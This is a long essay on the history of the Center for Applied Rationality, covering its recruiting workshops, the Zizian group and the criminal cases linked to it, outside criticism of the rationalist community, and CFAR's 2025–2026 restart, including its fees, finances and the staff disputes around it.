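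People must take most things on trust, which is the starting point of a later essay, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). One reader replied to TsviBT that delegating one's beliefs saves much effort and probably makes them more accurate, provided that one delegates to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. That argument gives little support for deferring to MIRI, whose views were contrarian. Another reader suggested that researchers should defer about which questions are worth investigating but not about the answers. That rule seems about right for someone planning to do original research on AI alignment, but the workshops that Salamon describes often rewarded people for deferring about the answers.

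### Other explanations

A former CFAR employee thought Salamon's account made the problem look too easy, as if a better-run organisation would have solved it. Under Pete Michaud, CFAR had been trying to find and train people who could respond effectively to existential risk. There may not have been many such people, and nobody knew how to recognise them. The training might also take ten years to show results, in which case staff would have kept changing it because of misleading early signs. Salamon replied that she too had been trying to describe obstacles that any group would face.

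A shortage of suitable people could explain why CFAR produced few outstanding researchers. It does not explain as well why the 2015 survey found no clear improvement in reasoning among ordinary guests, who did not need to be outstanding to improve a little. Slow feedback accounts for both results more easily, and it is part of Salamon's own explanation. If nobody can tell which classes work, the classes will not improve much, whoever takes them and whatever the staff's motives are.

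Staff turnover probably did some harm. Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook, left in 2019. Another employee, who quit at the start of 2021, advised people against working for CFAR as a way to build their skills, because it was "unusually likely to be bad for you". Salamon remembers many of the staff working more than sixty hours a week. But the later departures cannot be the main reason CFAR lacked notable discoveries, because it already lacked them in January 2016, when Sabien had only recently joined and Julia Galef was still president.

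There may also have been little more to teach. The reader whose question prompted *Comment reply* had listed five possible explanations, the first being that training cannot do much about whatever holds people back. Salamon said she would discuss only the explanations that seemed at least partly right to her, and she left this one out. But this explanation fits the experiments on forecasting and bias fairly well, since people mostly improved on exercises like the ones they had practised. It may be possible to teach people to avoid common mistakes, but there may be no general skill of thinking well about something nobody yet understands.

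Salamon's explanation and this one imply different results for whoever tries next. If the pressure to recruit and impress held CFAR back, teachers who have no cause to recruit for and who test their techniques on real problems should make noticeably more progress than CFAR did. If they make about the same progress, it will be harder to blame CFAR's motives.

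## 2019 to 2026: a breakaway group and criticism from outside

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate and keen reader of LessWrong, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists there. Housing was expensive, and in 2017 she began gathering people to live on boats, including an old tugboat that they sailed down from Alaska. She attended CFAR's events, where staff found some of her behaviour and beliefs strange, including a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different values and even different genders. Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship programme, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns.

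The press later called LaSota and her friends "Zizians", a name they reject. The group accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, of using donors' money to pay off a former employee who had made serious accusations against MIRI's leaders, and of ignoring animals in their plans for safe AI. In December 2019 Pete Michaud, who had run CFAR until early 2018, publicly defended Salamon against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations". CFAR had shut LaSota out, which gave her a grievance, but that doesn't settle whether any of the accusations was true.

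On 15 November 2019, LaSota and three others protested in Guy Fawkes masks at a camp in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. The protest frightened children nearby. Police sent in SWAT teams, closed miles of highway and arrested all four protesters. The reunion resumed the next day, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. LessWrong banned LaSota and another of the protesters from commenting for hostile comments they made during CFAR's public question session that December.

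### Six deaths and the charges

ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press story, links the group to six deaths since 2022. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot and killed Emma Borhanian, one of the four protesters, during what he described as an attack on him by several people. On New Year's Eve, Rita and Richard Zajko were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify about the attack. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and group member Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout in Vermont.

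Two people are due to stand trial in January 2027 over the attack on Lind, and prosecutors have charged a young data scientist with murdering him. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that the hearing in late September was the first in over a year, and that the judge, worried about how slowly the lawyers were sharing evidence, set another for 23 November. In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, which she had already denied.

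LaSota faces Maryland state charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would act as her own lawyer in the federal case. Her attorneys had earlier said she denied forming a cult. No court has convicted LaSota, Youngblut or Michelle Zajko of a killing.

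Outside writers have used this case and older complaints to make three charges against CFAR and the people around it: that the training harms people, that it recruits them indirectly, and that a closed circle gained influence without accountability. Each charge could be true even if the other two were false. For example, a course could recruit people indirectly without harming them.

### Whether the training harms people

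In an August 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan asked why a community devoted to clear thinking had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been close to such groups, including the Zizians and Leverage Research. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. An outside reporter would probably have heard less from them, but might also have been harder on the community.

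Several interviewees thought that Yudkowsky's Sequences provided the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads them as promising that there is an art of thinking better, that somebody has worked it out, and that people who learn it can help decide humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems, such as little money, poor mental health or no family to go back to. These people also find it hardest to leave a group that treats them badly.

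Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the Zizians became violent because they believed in an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. Many academics, by contrast, think that beliefs matter less in groups like this than the leader's manipulation or the lack of sleep.

Such a rule works only against people who can predict the fight. Suppose that a person loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by fighting. Someone known to give in might receive twenty threats and lose 200, while someone known to always fight would receive none and lose nothing. But if even one of the twenty people fails to predict the fight, or is only asking for rent and doesn't mean it as a threat, the fighter loses 1,000. MIRI's researchers had good reason to study how to act when others can predict you, because one computer program may be able to read another's code.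 Landlords and border agents can't read anybody's code, and the theory is a very bad guide for a person who forgets this.

CFAR didn't teach this rule, but it encouraged people to act on their conclusions. Brennan describes two rationalist virtues as dangerous together. "Taking ideas seriously" means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency" means pursuing goals even by unusual or rule-breaking methods. Someone with both virtues and a mistaken belief will do more damage than someone who holds the same belief but goes on living normally. Brennan also credits these habits with some successes, such as the rationalists' early alarm about Covid.

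Brennan's criticism of CFAR itself was fairly mild. Brennan argued that groups did badly when they spent their time in very long, tense conversations about psychology and each other, and better when they had a task in the outside world. At Leverage, the people incubating a cryptocurrency did better than those holding ten-hour sessions on each other's minds. CFAR's work was teaching psychology, so by this rule it should have done badly, but Brennan thought it had not come close to being as bad as Leverage. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and kept the techniques that seemed to make workshop participants happier and better off. But Brennan found that CFAR had sometimes blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing people and giving therapy.

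That is a reasonable defence of the workshops, but it applies much better to the guests than to the staff. An hour with a volunteer could not show how years of debugging and Circling with colleagues would affect someone, and by Salamon's account CFAR's worst effects were on employees and would-be recruits. Brennan advises readers to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. AIRCS combined something like all three for its job candidates for only four days, but for some of the staff the arrangement lasted much longer.

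In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) makes a harsher charge, writing of "psychological workshops that former participants describe as coercive". Coercion means that people could not refuse or leave, or would have suffered serious consequences if they did. Ordinary guests at CFAR could go home, and could get a refund if the workshop disappointed them. The charge fits better where CFAR's managers required an unwilling employee to return to Circling, and perhaps where someone hoping for a job felt unable to object.

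One of Brennan's interviewees replied more generally that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse and bad workplaces are common everywhere, and a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one without. Nobody has compared how common such groups are among rationalists and among, say, graduate students or churchgoers of the same age, so the suggestion is untested. Brennan also found a rationalist group that had helped a vulnerable member. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early group house meant to recruit talented young rationalists. He believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He learned to program and got his first programming job.

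### Whether it recruits by indirect means

The earliest prominent version of the second charge appeared in The New York Times Magazine's profile of CFAR in January 2016. Its evidence was the story that Salamon took up rationality training to make people more receptive to Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. CFAR's best reply is that its staff evidently didn't hide this from the magazine's reporter, eleven months before they made AI safety their official focus.

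But few guests will have read everything about a workshop before booking it. Vice ran its own profile that May, with a headline about a workshop that "teaches people to think more like computers" and a subheading about making better choices. Someone drawn to CFAR by that headline would have had no reason to expect conversations about human extinction.

Duncan traces the recruiting further back, to "a Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline", meaning Yudkowsky's long retelling, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which LaSota read avidly. Fiction is an indirect way to interest people in a cause. Salamon's rule of December 2016, against doing anything that would work less well if people understood it, helps to identify which indirect methods are harmless. The novel may pass, since readers may enjoy it just as much after learning that Yudkowsky hoped it would lead some of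 them to his other ideas. The workshops CFAR ran in its publicly neutral years probably did not pass.

Even honest recruiting can hurt people. Many rationalists expect AI to end humanity unless somebody makes a heroic effort, Brennan writes, and this makes it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. Yet most people lack the skills for AI safety research or policy. Some collect rejections or drift between small grants, while the less lucky fall in with a dysfunctional group. By the end of 2019, only about one in twenty AIRCS guests had gone on to technical safety research. Most of the others presumably returned to good careers. But for anyone who had come to believe that no other work mattered, four days of excellent conversation followed by a rejection could be cruel, even if the staff had been frank throughout. Brennan recommends telling people early how small their chances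 of a job are, and no longer treating them as uncool if they do something else.

### Whether a closed circle gained influence

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Duncan's account, his post drew more than a hundred million views within a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and estimated the danger at more than one in ten within a decade. Writers who had paid little attention to the rationalists began asking who they were.

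Duncan answered that they are a social scene with overlapping friendships, love affairs and grants, and that its members staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. One of his examples was a ceremony in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people, some of whom worked on building or containing AI, sang about humanity's past and its possible end. He complained that people this close to one another are asking the public to trust them on regulation, though he said they are not a secret society.

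The blogger Venkatesh Rao writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that he has been friendly with many of the same people for almost twenty years. He considers their integrity at least equal to his own, and doesn't think their aims are generally malign. He is alarmed by a style of reasoning that handles uncertainty within a model well but makes it hard to doubt the model itself. Someone trained in it will readily move from 80% to 60% on a question, but finds it much harder to admit that another moral tradition or somebody's practical knowledge might reveal something the question leaves out. Rao thinks people who reason like this, and feel obliged to act on their conclusions, need checks on their power.

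Rao's criticism fits CFAR's interest in forecasting better than it fits the rest of the curriculum. Priya and Tom, the imaginary friends who used double crux on a job offer, illustrate his point rather well, since they chose their percentages carefully while taking the value of the safety group's research for granted. But CFAR also taught people to attend to feelings they could not yet put into words or numbers, and in 2020 its most influential leader came to doubt her whole way of working.

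Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, by the site's founder, Josh Marshall, gives the most important reply. Marshall finds the popular versions of these movements absurd, and it gives him pause that so many of the people warning about AI believe in them. But he adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine. The danger depends on what the machines can do and how well people can control them, and a warning can be correct even if everyone who gives it belongs to the same social circle.

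The parties do make agreement among these people weaker evidence. CFAR probably contributed to this by introducing them to each other, and some of them went on to found organisations or fund one another. Of the three charges, this one requires the least speculation about what anyone was thinking. It is also the hardest to attribute to CFAR alone, because LessWrong, shared houses and the AI companies brought the same people together.

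### How much a few extreme cases can show

LaSota went to CFAR's events, and the press has linked her friends to six deaths. This reveals little about the classes, because an ambitious young rationalist who moved to Berkeley in those years was quite likely to try CFAR, whatever they did afterwards. Suppose that 3,000 people belong to the Bay Area rationalist community and 1,000 of them have been to a CFAR workshop. If six members of the community formed a violent group for reasons unrelated to CFAR, an average of two would be alumni, and there would be a 91% chance of at least one.

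Some of the people involved may have had no contact with CFAR. According to Brennan, the man accused of murdering Lind seems to have had little to do even with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

A clean record would not have proved much either. If none of the 1,317 alumni on CFAR's website had had any contact with a violent group, the usual rule of thumb would exclude only a risk above about one in 440 per person. A course that turned one student in a thousand into a killer would be a disaster, but it could easily have had the same record. Complaints from employees and job candidates are better evidence of what CFAR was like, because far more people were in a position to complain and the complaints concern things CFAR's staff did.

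The cases do bear on how CFAR handled warnings. Some staff were uneasy about LaSota, as some had been about Brent Dill, and in both cases a committee or council decided not to exclude the person. Two similar mistakes in an organisation of that size suggest a weakness in its procedures, though the weakness looks greater in hindsight than it was. If staff had felt uneasy about fifty guests over the years and two had turned out to be dangerous, excluding all fifty would have shut out forty-eight harmless people, probably including some of the original thinkers CFAR most wanted.

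Exclusion can also isolate people further. Brennan recommends staying in touch with friends who are drifting into a bad group, and talking to them normally without attacking it, because isolation makes strange beliefs seem more plausible. Several people told Brennan that the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was vanishing from the internet for a few months. CFAR had to protect its other guests and could not reasonably have kept inviting LaSota for her own good, but once it stopped, fewer people who disagreed with her had a regular reason to talk to her.

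## 2025 to 2026: CFAR restarts without a recruiting aim

CFAR went quiet after the Prague workshops of 2022. In June 2025 it tested new material for three days at a summer camp in Berkeley, charging less than its old price of $3,900. Anna Salamon announced the full restart on 25 September in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, and called the first two workshops pilots. The first ran from 5 to 9 November in California, apparently at CFAR's own house in Bodega Bay, and CFAR wrote that it had gone "quite well". The second ran near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026.

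Salamon had expected to run about four workshops in 2026. By mid-June CFAR had run only the one near Austin. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, posted on 16 June, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is unclear whether it went ahead. If it did, CFAR was running at about half its planned pace.

### Old classes, new manners

About two-thirds of the classes are old ones, and the format is the same. One reader asked why CFAR, since it was starting again, had not tried weekly courses, coaching or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied in *More details on CFAR's new workshops* that CFAR does offer coaching, but she had learned better in a group. Around 2011 Andrew Critch spent hours teaching her his techniques one to one, and she couldn't learn them. Then she watched him teach a class and picked them up in an hour. He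 went more slowly for a group, nobody was waiting for her to answer, and she could see other people adapting the technique to themselves. The earlier tutoring may have helped too.

Most of the new material concerns what the staff call "who-ness". This is roughly the part of a person that takes pride in a piece of work and feels like its author, though Salamon has no technical definition of it. If you have spent all afternoon on a stew, you may want to cook again after someone notices that you toasted the spices first, whereas "very nice" does little for you. Salamon thinks a shortage of this kind of energy holds back more useful work than a shortage of time or money does. In one of the new classes, guests write down the easy questions they use to judge another person, answer them, and then talk to the person to find out how wrong their answers were.

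CFAR no longer teaches internal double crux, the technique that Salamon had used to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. CFAR dropped the technique from ordinary workshops shortly before the 2020 pause, and Salamon now thinks it often does harm.

All the instructors now work part-time, and CFAR pays them by the hour. In *What's going on at CFAR?* Salamon compares the old full-time staff to a travelling band whose exhausted members kept baring their souls because the show had to go on. She expects people with other work and friends to find it easier to say that CFAR should change course or close. She remains executive director. When a reader asked who was in charge, she replied that "the buck stops with me".

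The instructors also no longer present themselves as people who know the answers. Salamon wants the only difference in standing between them and the guests to be that the instructors have tested their classes. Jack Carroll, an instructor, had felt "at war" with guests at the old workshops, and later attributed this to the strain of having to represent CFAR and its skills. Carroll used to hide between classes, but in November had nothing to promote and found the guests easy to like.

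Two readers doubted that a teacher can give up authority so easily. One argued that an organisation with particular techniques to teach will inevitably direct people, and that calling this collaboration may disorient guests. This reader thought it would be clearer to tell them which parts are instruction and which are open. The other, who had attended a workshop run with MIRI in 2018, thought that when designated teachers have only a few days with students they may never see again, it is hard for them not to seem like experts treating patients. Both seem right, because staff who choose an exercise and decide when it ends have some power over the room even if they disclaim it.

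The second reader also asked what CFAR now offered that a growing number of emotional retreats did not. This reader had come to believe that people make bad decisions mostly because of emotional blocks. The reader thought CFAR's classes were poorly suited to, say, a man who has almost never cried, because he would keep having to check whether things are true. Salamon wants people to notice what they feel and then check it, and she is betting on teaching the two together. The reader agreed that people need both but suspected that they learn them better separately.

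### What became of AI risk

In 2016 CFAR worked out which classes it should teach by reasoning backwards from the goal of human survival. Salamon now writes that CFAR does not plan backwards from the goals of improving the outcome for AI, recruiting people to AI safety, or persuading anyone about AI policy.

She wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety; it's complicated", and promised a separate post about them. She did mention one connection. She thinks the rationalist community has tended to help AI companies, and she hopes people will be less inclined to do so if they get used to asking whether their work produces anything they directly feel good about. She also said that she no longer teaches in "emergency mode", and expects to notice more about the people she teaches as a result.

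A reader of the September announcement asked whether the workshops served any values that she would not let AI override. Her principles offer some protection against this. She plans to review them every three months and to say publicly if she changes her mind, though she stresses that they are not promises. She also gave careful assurances in her 2016 posts, but this time she says she would rather close CFAR than go back.

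A workshop can affect AI even if nobody intends it to. One former participant wrote that CFAR had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). They had really enjoyed the workshop, but ten years later they thought its first result was bad. They also suspected that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers. If CFAR stops steering people towards safety work, some participants will still go into AI, and CFAR will have less reason to find out what they do there.

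### A rule about costs, and what it would have meant in 2018

One principle is that CFAR should incur no large costs "without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring". Salamon describes this as her best attempt to state what she changed her mind about in 2020.

CFAR relies mainly on its staff's time, its guests' willingness to try odd things with their minds, and money. Each of these supplies should have a keeper who understands what keeps it coming, uses it only in ways that make sense to them, and sees enough of the results to change their mind. Hope is enough for a small experiment, but for a large commitment the keeper needs to be convinced that similar commitments have worked out. People may still get hurt now and then, but CFAR must not come to depend on anything that regularly leaves them worse off.

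She uses chess to explain the point about understanding. If you play your own moves, your opponent shows you what was wrong with your ideas. You are likely to learn less from playing moves a friend recommends, because the ideas behind them weren't yours.

The AIRCS workshops of 2018 and 2019 show what the rule would have changed. They used about 250 places of four days each, or 1,000 days of guests' time, along with about a third of CFAR's staff time and a good deal of MIRI's money. People justified this by a chain of results:

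1. The workshops would find good engineers.
2. The engineers would advance MIRI's research.
3. The research would make it less likely that AI destroys humanity.

Feedback on the first step was good, because an employer soon finds out whether a new engineer can do the job. On the second step, MIRI's leaders could see how the research was going, and by the end of 2020 they had concluded that it had largely failed. But the research was secret, so most of CFAR's staff, the guests and the donors could not see this. (Salamon sat on MIRI's board and may have seen more.) Nobody had any feedback on the third step, which was the one that made the sixty-hour weeks seem worthwhile.

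Under the new rule, CFAR could have run two or three of these workshops as an experiment. It should have expanded to nine a year only if the people bearing the costs could follow the research, or had found the workshops worthwhile for reasons they could check themselves. Some guests clearly did find them worthwhile, so the rule might have left CFAR with a smaller programme rather than none.

The rule seems to discourage efforts to prevent any disaster that happens only once. A smoke alarm may hang on the ceiling for twenty years without saving anyone, but its owner can press the test button and read about how people fared in other houses that caught fire. Human extinction has no earlier cases to learn from. If the twenty or so people who worked on AI risk in 2008 had followed the rule strictly, they would have had to keep their efforts small. Salamon recommends the rule for running an organisation,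 with a neighbourhood bakery as her other example, and does not claim that it settles how much the world should spend on AI safety. An organisation that follows it will pass up some long shots that would have succeeded.

Her second argument for the rule is that guests who practise deferring to instructors about strange mental exercises, because this will supposedly help with AI risk one day, may later defer to someone running a cult. This argument applies whether or not the long shots pay off. She added that she was speaking from experience.

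### Fees, losses and an appeal

A place at the pilots cost $5,000 for people earning more than $170,000 a year and $2,000 for those under 25 or earning less than $75,000, with a sliding scale in between. The top fee was lower than the old one after inflation, since $3,900 in 2012 was worth about $5,500 in 2025. CFAR kept its refund offer.

The November workshop lost about $28,400. If 25 people came, CFAR subsidised each by about $1,100. Salamon thought that 25 guests paying the full $5,000 would have produced a profit, but a workshop that attracts students and people in their early twenties is unlikely to get that many at full price.

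In late December CFAR had about $129,000, enough for some four months. Its forecasts for 2026 were roughly these:

| Item | Net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay house: $285,000 in costs, less $200,000 in bookings by other groups | $85,000 |
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Developing classes | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

The workshop figure is four times the November loss, plus $17,000, presumably for hiring the ranch near Austin. Subtracting the money in hand from the total leaves $183,600 to raise, close to the $200,000 that Salamon said CFAR needed to reach the end of 2026 comfortably. She set a basic target of $125,000 for the appeal and a higher one of $200,000.

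It is unclear how much the appeal raised. CFAR was still announcing workshops in June, when the money it had in December would have run out, so it must have found more. It also had the house, which it could sell to pay for a few more years.

Salamon welcomed $20 from anyone who wanted to say hello, and larger sums from people whom CFAR had helped or who wanted to follow the experiment. She was wary of effective altruists looking for an efficient way to save lives, because CFAR no longer offered that. Yet she expected some of the money to come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the old CFAR. The new CFAR had stopped promising recruits to such funders, but it had not yet shown that it could operate without their money.

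### Sabien's warning and Salamon's answer

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook and left in 2019, replied to the September announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said he had directly observed that certain staff did not reliably have participants' best interests at heart. According to him, they had agendas, often unstated and not only about AI, which could put a guest's interests second, third or lower. He thought more than 95% of guests had had no such problem. But he said the same people had gone wrong in new ways after each attempt to improve, so he gave little weight to their claims to have changed. In June 2022 he had emailed at least one of them to say that they should leave any restart to others, and had received no reply.

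Salamon denied this, saying that she had felt a duty of care towards guests then and still did, and that she and her colleagues had always followed the basic rules of decent treatment. The mistakes she regretted concerned how groups come to share a story, not what CFAR owed to each guest. She said she had generally told people when she had an agenda such as recruiting. Another reader replied that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, and she conceded that this might be true.

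Sabien named no incidents. One reader complained that a charge without details would keep CFAR under suspicion for years because nobody could answer it. Sabien said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he wished he didn't have. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the account of someone who spent three years on CFAR's staff against that of Salamon, its leader. A former colleague who had worked on AIRCS broadly supported Salamon.

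Salamon's and Sabien's accounts overlap more than their argument suggests. Salamon has admitted that her fear of AI risk decided which guests at the old workshops seemed worth her attention. Sabien had said that staff sometimes thought they could make some interesting use of a guest. They still dispute whether anyone went beyond favouring some guests and manipulated or exploited them.

Guests' ratings can't settle this. If 5% of guests have a bad experience, a workshop of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one such guest, but the average rating can still be high. If 24 people rate the workshop 9.5 out of 10 and one rates it 2, the average is 9.2, the same figure CFAR displays on its front page. Also, a guest whom an instructor had steered skilfully might rate the workshop 10.

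Other former staff were glad to see CFAR back. Salamon names Adam Scholl and Lauren Lee among those who said so publicly. Leah, who was an instructor for a year in CFAR's early days, used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain", and she had never worked there to reduce existential risk. When she asked how well her description fitted the new CFAR, Salamon rated it about five out of ten. Salamon also reported that several old friends and colleagues had privately doubted that restarting was a good idea. She wrote that before 2020 public criticism of this kind used to make her panic, because she thought the staff would lose heart, but this time she described the objections in her appeal for money.

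Salamon used the same appeal to announce that CFAR might bring back one of its founders, Michael "Valentine" Smith, as a workshop instructor. Seven years earlier CFAR had said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer roles, though he remained welcome among the alumni. On the page she linked to, that statement is about an unnamed staff member and appears under a heading about the 2017 European summer programme, where Brent Dill had invited a student to leave early with him. Salamon had worked with Smith for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it wholesome. Her stated reservation was that his manner is more charismatic than she now wants in an instructor. A former colleague had listed both Salamon and Smith among people with unusually strong effects on others.

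Salamon also says that safety and vetting are not CFAR's highest priority, and that she is not especially good at telling who has a bad character. After the cases of Dill and LaSota, guests may appreciate her candour but still want someone who is better at judging character to do the vetting.

### What guests have said so far

The guests' favourite activity in November was Questing, which took up three and a half hours of the last day. Partners take ten-minute turns in which one works on anything they like and the other helps as directed. Similar exercises at the old workshops had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but Questing felt friendly. Salamon took this, along with her own ease around the guests, as a sign that CFAR had stopped trying to do things to people. This is encouraging, though she is judging her own conduct, and people who sign up for the first workshop in three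 years may be unusually well disposed toward CFAR.

In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a guest describes saving at least twenty hours on a research problem by talking it through with instructors during Questing. The guest thought they could probably have got the same advice elsewhere, but would not have brought the problem up in an ordinary setting. They had spent a day flying in from Australia and weren't sure the trip had been worth it overall. An instructor at the workshop had little hope of teaching anyone all of some nineteen skills from nothing, but more hope of finding people who already had seventeen and teaching them the other two. If the workshops help in this way, CFAR will depend as heavily as ever on whom it admits.

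Someone in rural Spain who helped with CFAR's online test sessions, where staff try out unfinished classes, found much of the material confusing and could not always tell it from therapy. A guest at the 2022 Prague workshops liked the people and the atmosphere, but thought the techniques were not very different from those in a time-management course with some group coaching. The guest also asked what CFAR had learned from Prague, and was pleased not to see Circling on the list of classics.

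None of this tests whether teachers who aren't recruiting for a cause can teach people to think better. Salamon asked readers what data to collect, and one suggested that CFAR and other groups ask their members the same questions. For example, half the people in each group would estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine are still at war at some future date, and the other half the chance that they are still at war and Vladimir Putin is dead. The second can't be more likely than the first, so a group whose second half gives the higher average has made an error, however enthusiastic its members are. The Austin guest proposed comparing CFAR's guests with people who go to a rationalist meetup. With 75 people on each side, the most that three workshops could supply, the comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, about the size of the largest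 gain in the 2015 survey (0.45).

Salamon also suspects that the old workshops subtly damaged some people's skills and tastes in ways that neither they nor the staff could easily track, and she thinks the new ones will sometimes do the same. She expects a survey to miss this harm. She would like guests to have more contact with physical reality while they tinker with their minds, and envies the people at Burning Man who have to repair an electronic sculpture in a windstorm without spare parts. One reader offered to run data puzzles with definite right answers during the workshops. Salamon worried that screens would spoil the mood, but said she would follow CFAR's own advice and spend five timed minutes on the idea before declaring it impossible.
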